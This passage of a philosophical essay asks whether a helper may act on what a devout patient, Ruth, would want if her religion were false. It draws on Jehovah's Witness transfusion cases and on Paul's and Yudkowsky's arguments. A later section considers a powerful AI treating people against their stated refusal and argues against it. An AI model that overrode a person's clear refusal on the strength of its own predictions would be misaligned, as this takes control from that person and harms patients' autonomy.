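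Both projects compared a model's answers with those of people who had changed little since supplying the information. Neither tested whether a model could predict what someone would want after a change of religious belief. That is harder, because an interview with a devout woman contains almost nothing about her life without God. The model might fill the gap with what atheists typically say, giving fluent, sensible answers for Ruth that resemble other people's published accounts of losing their faith.

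Researchers could test whether a model can predict what believers would want without their religion. They would interview a large number of believers, have the model make a prediction for each one, and hide the predictions from participants and interviewers. Some participants would later leave their religion, and the researchers could compare what they then wanted with what the model had predicted. If 3% left within five years, 10,000 interviews would produce 300 people to compare. The researchers should also test a much simpler method, which predicts that people will go on wanting whatever they already wanted for non-religious reasons. If the model did no better than that, someone trying to help a believer would do better to ask her what she already wants for non-religious reasons.

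## When the extrapolated preference may count against the stated one

Suppose the helper has worked out that Ruth would want the treatment if her religion were false, and has good reason to trust the result. Ruth is in hospital and has just refused it. The helper could use the answer in four ways:

- to choose what information to offer her;
- to interpret an instruction of hers that isn't clear;
- to decide for her if she can no longer speak;
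- to justify treating her although she has refused.

Each use leaves Ruth with less control than the one before, so each needs a stronger justification. Doctors and judges have faced real cases of this kind, many involving Jehovah's Witnesses. Witnesses believe the Bible's rules against eating blood also forbid transfusions, and they often refuse blood even when they may die without it.

### Offering information

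Telling Ruth something leaves the decision with her. Savulescu and Momeyer (1997), in *Should informed consent be based on rational beliefs?*, think that doctors should help patients to think rationally as well as inform them. Information helps patients to hold true beliefs about their choice, but someone can hear all the facts and still reason badly about them. On this view, a patient can make an unwise choice autonomously, but the choice should rest on rational beliefs. This is much more demanding than what *Misaligned hope and conviction in health care* calls the "thin view", on which patients only have to understand certain facts, such as that an operation requires a general anaesthetic.

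Savulescu and Momeyer use the example of Jehovah's Witnesses, whose refusal of blood they call irrational. Bock (2012) sets out their two reasons in *Jehovah's Witnesses and autonomy*. They think Witnesses ignore evidence, because a very literal reading of the Bible overlooks its historical context and the disagreements between its books. They also think Witnesses are inconsistent, since Christians drink the "blood" of Jesus at communion and Paul taught believers to live by faith and not as slaves to the law.

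They conclude that doctors should reason with such patients and not abandon them to irrationality. This duty to talk doesn't by itself permit a doctor to transfuse a patient who has listened and still refuses.

Bock replies that Witnesses regard communion wine as a symbol, so drinking it isn't consuming blood. And Paul himself delivered the message, recorded in Acts, that told converts to abstain from blood. Bock doubts that anything could change a Witness's mind except evidence from God or the afterlife. That seems to concede part of the charge, because a belief that nothing in this life could correct is not very responsive to evidence. His better reply is that people often have to rely on teachers they trust. Most people, religious or not, would fail if they had to test their beliefs against opposing views before a doctor would respect their decisions. For example, few people who agree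 to take an antibiotic could defend the germ theory of disease.

Bock doesn't consider a religion rational if it threatens to expel members for asking probing questions or discussing their beliefs with outsiders.

Even a doctor who agrees with Savulescu and Momeyer has to decide what to tell Ruth. *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics* (Pugh, 2020) describes the test English courts use in negligence cases. Doctors have to disclose whatever a reasonable patient would probably consider important, and anything else they should realise matters to this particular patient. Ruth would care enormously that other congregations of her faith allow the treatment, but probably not about her surgeon's reasons for being an atheist. The extrapolation helps here because it shows that she refuses only because of the ban, so facts about the ban are worth mentioning.

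But a sick woman who depends on her doctor can't easily walk away from an argument, and she may not want to know if her religion is false. The doctor may also know very little about her religion. The doctor could reasonably ask Ruth in private whether she wants to discuss the ban, and drop the subject if she says no.

### Interpreting an unclear instruction

Suppose that Ruth is unconscious and carries a card refusing "any treatment my faith forbids", and that her doctors can't tell whether this includes a new version of the treatment. Similar problems arise with Witnesses. According to the medical articles that Bock quotes, they refuse whole blood, red cells and plasma, but each Witness decides whether to accept albumin, a protein extracted from blood. Many also accept equipment that returns their own blood to them during surgery, as long as the blood never stops circulating. If a card says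 only "no blood", the surgeon can't tell whether the patient would accept albumin or this equipment.

The doctors should ask somebody who knows Ruth and her congregation what she meant when she signed the card. Choosing the reading she would favour if her religion were false would not help them find out. Without her religion, she would think that nobody had ever issued the ban, so she would be happy for them to read the card as permitting everything.

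Her extrapolated preference may still help if her faith leaves the new treatment to each member's conscience. It shows that she very much wants to live, which is a reason to think she would have accepted whatever her conscience allowed. But evidence of her actual scruples should count for more. If she had told her sister that she would rather be too strict than too lax, the doctors should follow that.

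### Deciding for someone who can't speak

When a patient can't decide, someone else may have to use substituted judgment, which means choosing as she would have chosen if she had been able to. This is also a kind of extrapolation, but it restores only her ability to decide and keeps her beliefs as they are. Someone using it for Ruth would refuse the treatment. The helper's extrapolation also removes her religion. The two are easy to confuse because people describe both as "what she would have wanted".

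Using the helper's version would give Ruth decades more life if her religion is false, and she can't feel anyone overruling her while she is unconscious. But these reasons aren't enough, or believers would lose the protection of their religious wishes whenever they fainted. People write instructions for doctors because they may be unable to object.

In *Re T* (1992), the English Court of Appeal considered the case of a pregnant woman who had been in a car accident. She wasn't a Jehovah's Witness, but her mother was. After spending time alone with her mother, she told hospital staff she didn't want blood and signed a refusal form. She later became critically ill, and her father and boyfriend went to court. The judges allowed doctors to transfuse her. They found that her mother's influence and her own condition had undermined the refusal, and that she hadn't meant it to apply if she would die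 without blood.

In the same case, Lord Donaldson said that competent patients have an absolute right to choose, whether their reasons are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent" (quoted in Pugh). The judges had to decide whether the refusal was really hers and whether it applied to the emergency, not whether Witnesses are right about blood.

*HE v A Hospital NHS Trust* (2003) concerned a woman known as AE who, as a Jehovah's Witness, had signed a form refusing blood. Two years later, she was gravely ill and couldn't speak for herself. Her father told the High Court that she was engaged to a Muslim, had promised to follow his religion, and had stopped going to Witness meetings. Under the form's terms, she could revoke her refusal only in writing, but the judge held that people can't bind themselves in this way. Her refusal had rested entirely on her faith as a Witness, so it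 no longer applied once she decided to give up that faith. He also held that if there is real doubt about whether a refusal still stands, doctors should preserve life.

In *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the case of a Jehovah's Witness who had taken great care to make her wishes clear. In 2017 she registered a refusal of blood and gave someone a power of attorney that repeated it. The next year she was admitted to hospital with serious internal bleeding and signed another. The hospital transferred her to one in Madrid that offered treatment without transfusions. Before she arrived, doctors there faxed a judge, saying she had verbally refused "all types of treatment". The judge didn't know who she was or exactly what she wanted, and authorised anything needed to save her life. The doctors gave her blood without telling her about the decision.

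The court unanimously found a violation of her right to respect for private life and awarded her €12,000. It accepted that the doctors had saved her life. But the judge in Madrid had decided without essential information about her written refusals, and nobody had properly settled whether she could still decide for herself.

The court also said that for doctors to rely on a refusal in an emergency, the patient must have made it freely, with legal capacity and an understanding of what could happen. The refusal must be clear, apply to the situation and represent the patient's current position. If doctors have reasonable grounds to doubt any of this, they should make reasonable efforts to resolve the doubt. If they can't, they should protect the patient's life.

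The court's conditions concern what the patient has decided, and what she would want if her religion were false is no evidence that she has changed her mind. A helper might argue that she may not entirely mean her refusal if she would otherwise want the treatment, but that reasoning would make nearly every religious refusal doubtful, however often the patient had repeated it.

### Changing one's faith and being imagined without it

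AE's refusal lapsed because the judge accepted that she had really changed her faith. He had to infer this from what her family said, and he could have been wrong, but he was deciding whether a change had already happened. Ruth hasn't changed her faith. Even if she would choose differently without it, others can't act as though she already had, just as an employer can't replace a man because he would resign if he won the lottery.

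A real change of belief also determines which new beliefs matter. Ruth would want the treatment if there were no God, but she would refuse it if a rival religion that also forbids it were true. Both are correct answers about what she would want. A helper who acts on the first and ignores the second must think that there is probably no God, although the extrapolation only required supposing so.

We do act on hypothetical changes of belief, as when we give Fred box B before he learns where the diamond is. But we expect Fred to thank us as soon as he looks inside, and we could tell him first if there were time. Ruth has given no permission to be treated while she still believes. If she lost her faith next month, she could ask for the treatment herself, and she could even sign an instruction now that would take effect only if that happened.

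### Overriding a refusal

BioEdge (2025), a bioethics news site, reports an argument by a writer named Cheng for overriding some refusals of blood transfusions. Cheng assumes that people are only as autonomous as they are rational, and he considers the Jehovah's Witnesses' belief about blood irrational. He concludes that doctors who respect a Witness's autonomy should usually give the transfusion.

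The conclusion doesn't follow even if the belief is irrational. A transfusion doesn't make a Witness think more clearly, and doctors who force one on her take away a choice that Cheng considers defective and leave her with none. He could argue that the transfusion keeps her alive to make better choices later, but that argument relies on the value of her future autonomy, which needs to be weighed against what the doctors are doing to her now.

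It is also hard to devise a test of rationality that discounts only the preferences that should be discounted. Pugh points out that a standard of autonomy can be too demanding, so that people lose authority over decisions that deserve respect, or too lax, so that we defer to harmful decisions that aren't autonomous. Bock thinks a strict demand for consistency would count against physicists, who describe light as both a wave and a particle. In *Medicine, ethics and religion*, Orr and Genesen answer Savulescu in a related dispute about whether doctors should honour requests for "inappropriate treatment". They object to the view that medicine and atheism are rational and religion isn't.

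A helper might instead claim that Ruth lacks the mental capacity to refuse. In England, capacity requires being able to weigh the relevant information. Pugh describes a judge who found that a woman with anorexia couldn't do this because her fear of gaining weight overpowered all other thoughts. Ruth's faith could look similar, but she can say what the years with her children are worth to her and why obedience is worth more, so she has weighed the two, even if the helper would weigh them differently.

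Ruth also believes what her doctors tell her about her illness. *Wish to die trying to live* discusses a patient who didn't accept that she was dying. It distinguishes people who can't believe their doctors from those who choose not to, and argues that only the first group may lack capacity. Ruth belongs to neither group, because she disagrees with her doctors about God, not medicine.

Doctors should also apply the same standard to Ruth's decision whether she accepts or refuses treatment. *Mental Capacity Law, Autonomy, and Best Interests* speculates that a Witness's consent to a transfusion would be more readily respected than her refusal, even if she wouldn't endorse the consent on reflection. Suppose Ruth is frightened at three in the morning and agrees to the treatment. If the hospital accepts this immediately but questions the calm refusal she gave at noon, it isn't really testing how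 rational she is.

### What force would cost her

Forcing the treatment on Ruth is difficult to justify even by her own values. Suppose being forced is itself worth −6 to her, and that if her religion is true, she would lose the 100 for obedience just as if she had agreed. Using the numbers in the original treatment table, forced treatment is worth 10 − 6 = 4 whether or not her religion is true. Refusal is worth 100 if her religion is true and 0 if it is false. So a helper whose credence in her religion was above 0.04 would expect leaving her alone to be better by her values.

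The result changes if her faith doesn't blame people for what others do to them. According to *Jehovah's Witnesses and Their Compliance with Regulations on Smoking and Blood Treatment*, Witnesses don't regard a transfusion that someone receives against their will as that person's sin. If Ruth's faith agrees, she keeps the 100 and also gains the years with her children:

| | Her religion is true | Her religion is false |
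|---|---|---|
| Refusal respected | 100 | 0 |
| Forced treatment, if force costs her 6 | 104 | 4 |
| Forced treatment, if force costs her 15 | 95 | −5 |

Now it doesn't matter whether there is a God. Force is better for her in both columns if being forced harms her by less than 10, and worse in both if it harms her by more. Bock mentions reports of Witness parents who are relieved when someone else makes a decision about their child for them, but the woman in the Spanish case reportedly compared her transfusions to rape. Doctors can't safely guess which of them Ruth would resemble, and they can't easily ask her, because saying she wouldn't mind might count as consenting, which her religion forbids.

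These sums also leave out other patients. If believers knew hospitals might treat them by force, some would stay away, even when they had illnesses their religion allows doctors to treat.

*Responding to Religious Reasons in Medicine* (2003), a dissertation that also uses a Witness as its main example, describes a third option besides coercing patients and simply respecting their right to decide. Doctors can respectfully tolerate a decision while still criticizing it. Ruth's doctor could tell her that he thinks she is making a terrible mistake, and then make sure that nobody treats her against her will.

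### Friends and genies

Yudkowsky thinks a helpful person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people aren't reliable enough at extrapolating and are too inclined to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". He wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to be following someone's volition while that person protested. He allows for exceptions, such as parents and children.

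Ruth might readily agree with part of the extrapolation. If the helper said, "You'd want this treatment if God hadn't forbidden it", she might answer, "Of course I would." But she still thinks God has forbidden the treatment, so the helper can't treat her answer as permission.

Yudkowsky has a different rule for very powerful systems. He imagines giving Fred a genie that tries to explain why his wish is dangerous. Fred tells it to stop talking back and follow orders, so it grants the wish and he dies. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between killing Fred this way and shooting him. "Genies ain't human, humans ain't genies," he writes, so the two need different precautions.

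Unlike a friend, a powerful AI might predict people very accurately and have no urge to run their lives. But even a perfect prediction of what Ruth would want if there were no God wouldn't show that there is no God, which is what she and the helper disagree about. To treat her like Fred, the system would need to know that her religion was false, and other people would need a way to check that it knew.

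The genie also harms Fred by doing what he asks, whereas Ruth is asking the hospital to leave her alone. Refusing to give someone a dangerous object interferes with them much less than operating on them does. So the example supports building a system that declines some requests, but gives little support for letting it treat people who have said no.

Yudkowsky's safeguards don't settle Ruth's case either. He wants distant extrapolations to have much more power to prevent things than to bring them about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our very distant future selves will value cheesecake hugely, for reasons we can't understand. He doesn't think this justifies encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably does justify stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. In Ruth's case, both the extrapolated woman, who might say "Don't die for this", and the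 actual one, who says "Don't touch me", are asking the system to prevent something.

An AI's power is also a reason for more caution. A friend who is wrong about Ruth harms one person, but an AI used by many hospitals could make the same mistake about every devout patient. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) leaves open whether an AI should help someone to smoke if he values smoking only because he wrongly thinks it is harmless. The smoker seems closer to Fred than to Ruth, because the AI could show him the medical evidence and he might well change his mind.

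### Informed or corrupted

The helper may say that the extrapolated Ruth is just better informed, but Ruth may think that losing her faith has damaged that version of her. This makes it even harder to answer Rosati's question about why anyone should listen to such an adviser. *The Paradox of Empathy*, by the philosopher L. A. Paul, explains why Ruth's fear can be reasonable.

Paul is interested in transformative experiences, which teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and change what they care about most. She starts from the idea that an open-minded person should be willing to consider evidence for views they reject. To assess some of that evidence, they may have to imagine from the inside what it is like to hold the other view. But imagining it accurately enough could itself transform them. They can't know beforehand whether they would approve of the change, and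 by the time they know, it has already affected how they judge.

In Paul's version of the story of Ulysses and the Sirens, people who have heard the song say it revealed a deep truth to them, while those who haven't think it ruined the listeners' minds. Ulysses wants to know who is right, but he can't test the song by imagining it, because imagining it accurately would change him just as hearing it would.

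Her main example is a sceptic who refuses to try to see the world as a believer does. He fears becoming someone who finds the evidence for God convincing only because his judgement has deteriorated. At the end, she says that a believer is in the same position. Some believers think that people have a sense of the divine, like sight or hearing. Ruth could fear that living as an unbeliever would destroy hers, and that she would then mistake the loss for knowledge. If the extrapolated Ruth said that she saw clearly, Ruth wouldn't be reassured, because someone whose mind had been damaged would probably say the same.

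Paul calls this an argument for the rationality of closed-mindedness. She finds the result repugnant but says that she has no plausible counter-argument.

An unbeliever can reply that this would let anybody reject any correction, including a conspiracy theorist who won't read a newspaper. In *Risking Belief*, Schwenkler (2020) tries to separate the reasonable cases from the unreasonable ones by whether the person has knowledge. He thinks people shouldn't always protect their beliefs, but shouldn't always put them at risk either, because they are worse than they think at resisting bad arguments. A researcher who knows that an extremist ideology is false can use that fact as a reason to avoid being drawn in. A conspiracy theorist who merely believes that the newspapers are lying doesn't have the same justification for avoiding them.

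So the unbeliever may say that Ruth has no knowledge to protect, and if her religion is false, this is right, because nobody can know something false. But if her religion is true, she may have the knowledge that Schwenkler requires. He accepts that people can't always tell whether they know something or only believe it. He compares an atheist deciding whether to attend an emotional religious revival with a fundamentalist deciding whether to keep an open mind in a biology course. Each can see the experience as a threat to clear thinking, and each might later be grateful for it.

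The same reasoning could be used to overrule an atheist. Suppose he is ill in a hospital run by Ruth's congregation and asks for the treatment. The staff correctly conclude that he would refuse it if he knew their religion was true, so they withhold it for his own good. He protests that the man they are describing has been brainwashed, and they answer that this man is merely better informed. Anyone who would let an unbelieving helper overrule Ruth has to explain why these doctors may not overrule the atheist. It isn't enough to say that the doctors are wrong about God, since they would say the same about the helper.

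Whoever is right about God, Ruth can still refuse treatment next time if doctors treat her now, but the atheist dies if they don't treat him. This difference is a good reason to keep people alive while nobody knows what they have decided. It is a weaker reason to ignore a clear refusal, because Ruth thinks she could lose something she would never get back by disobeying God.

Paul's argument is a serious objection to deferring to a modelled Ruth who has lost her faith. It is a much weaker objection to a helper applying Ruth's present wishes to a world without God, because Ruth, still a believer, already wants to see her children grow up.

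### Whether the extrapolated Ruth is still Ruth

Paul distinguishes a person from a self. A person lasts through a whole life and consists of a series of selves, each with its own core preferences and values. Changing even one core preference can produce a new self. On this account, Ruth without her faith would be the same person but probably a different self. Paul also draws on Velleman's idea that I can regard a future self as mine only if I can imagine its point of view from the inside. Ruth may be unable to do that for a self who doesn't believe in God.

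This may describe how strange that woman would seem to her, but it is a poor guide to who gets to decide. Becoming a parent can also change someone's core preferences, and a new mother doesn't need her earlier self's permission to sell her motorbike. The judge in AE's case treated her as entitled to undo what she had signed as a Witness. If Ruth loses her faith next year, she can book the treatment without anyone needing to ask whether she is the same self as the woman who refused it.

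But being the same person wouldn't give the extrapolated Ruth authority over the actual one. Ruth will be the same person at seventy, and she may wish then that she had saved more at forty. Her bank can't use this as a reason to move her money now. A preference she would have only in a situation that may never arise has even less authority over what happens to her today.

The extrapolated Ruth could also provide useful evidence about Ruth without being the same self, just as Ruth's sister could. How useful she is depends on the wish. If she wants the treatment because she longs to see her children grow up, her wish rests on something Ruth already cares about. But if she wants to spend her Sundays by the sea because she came to love sailing during ten imagined years without God, a helper who bought Ruth a boat would be acting on someone else's wish.
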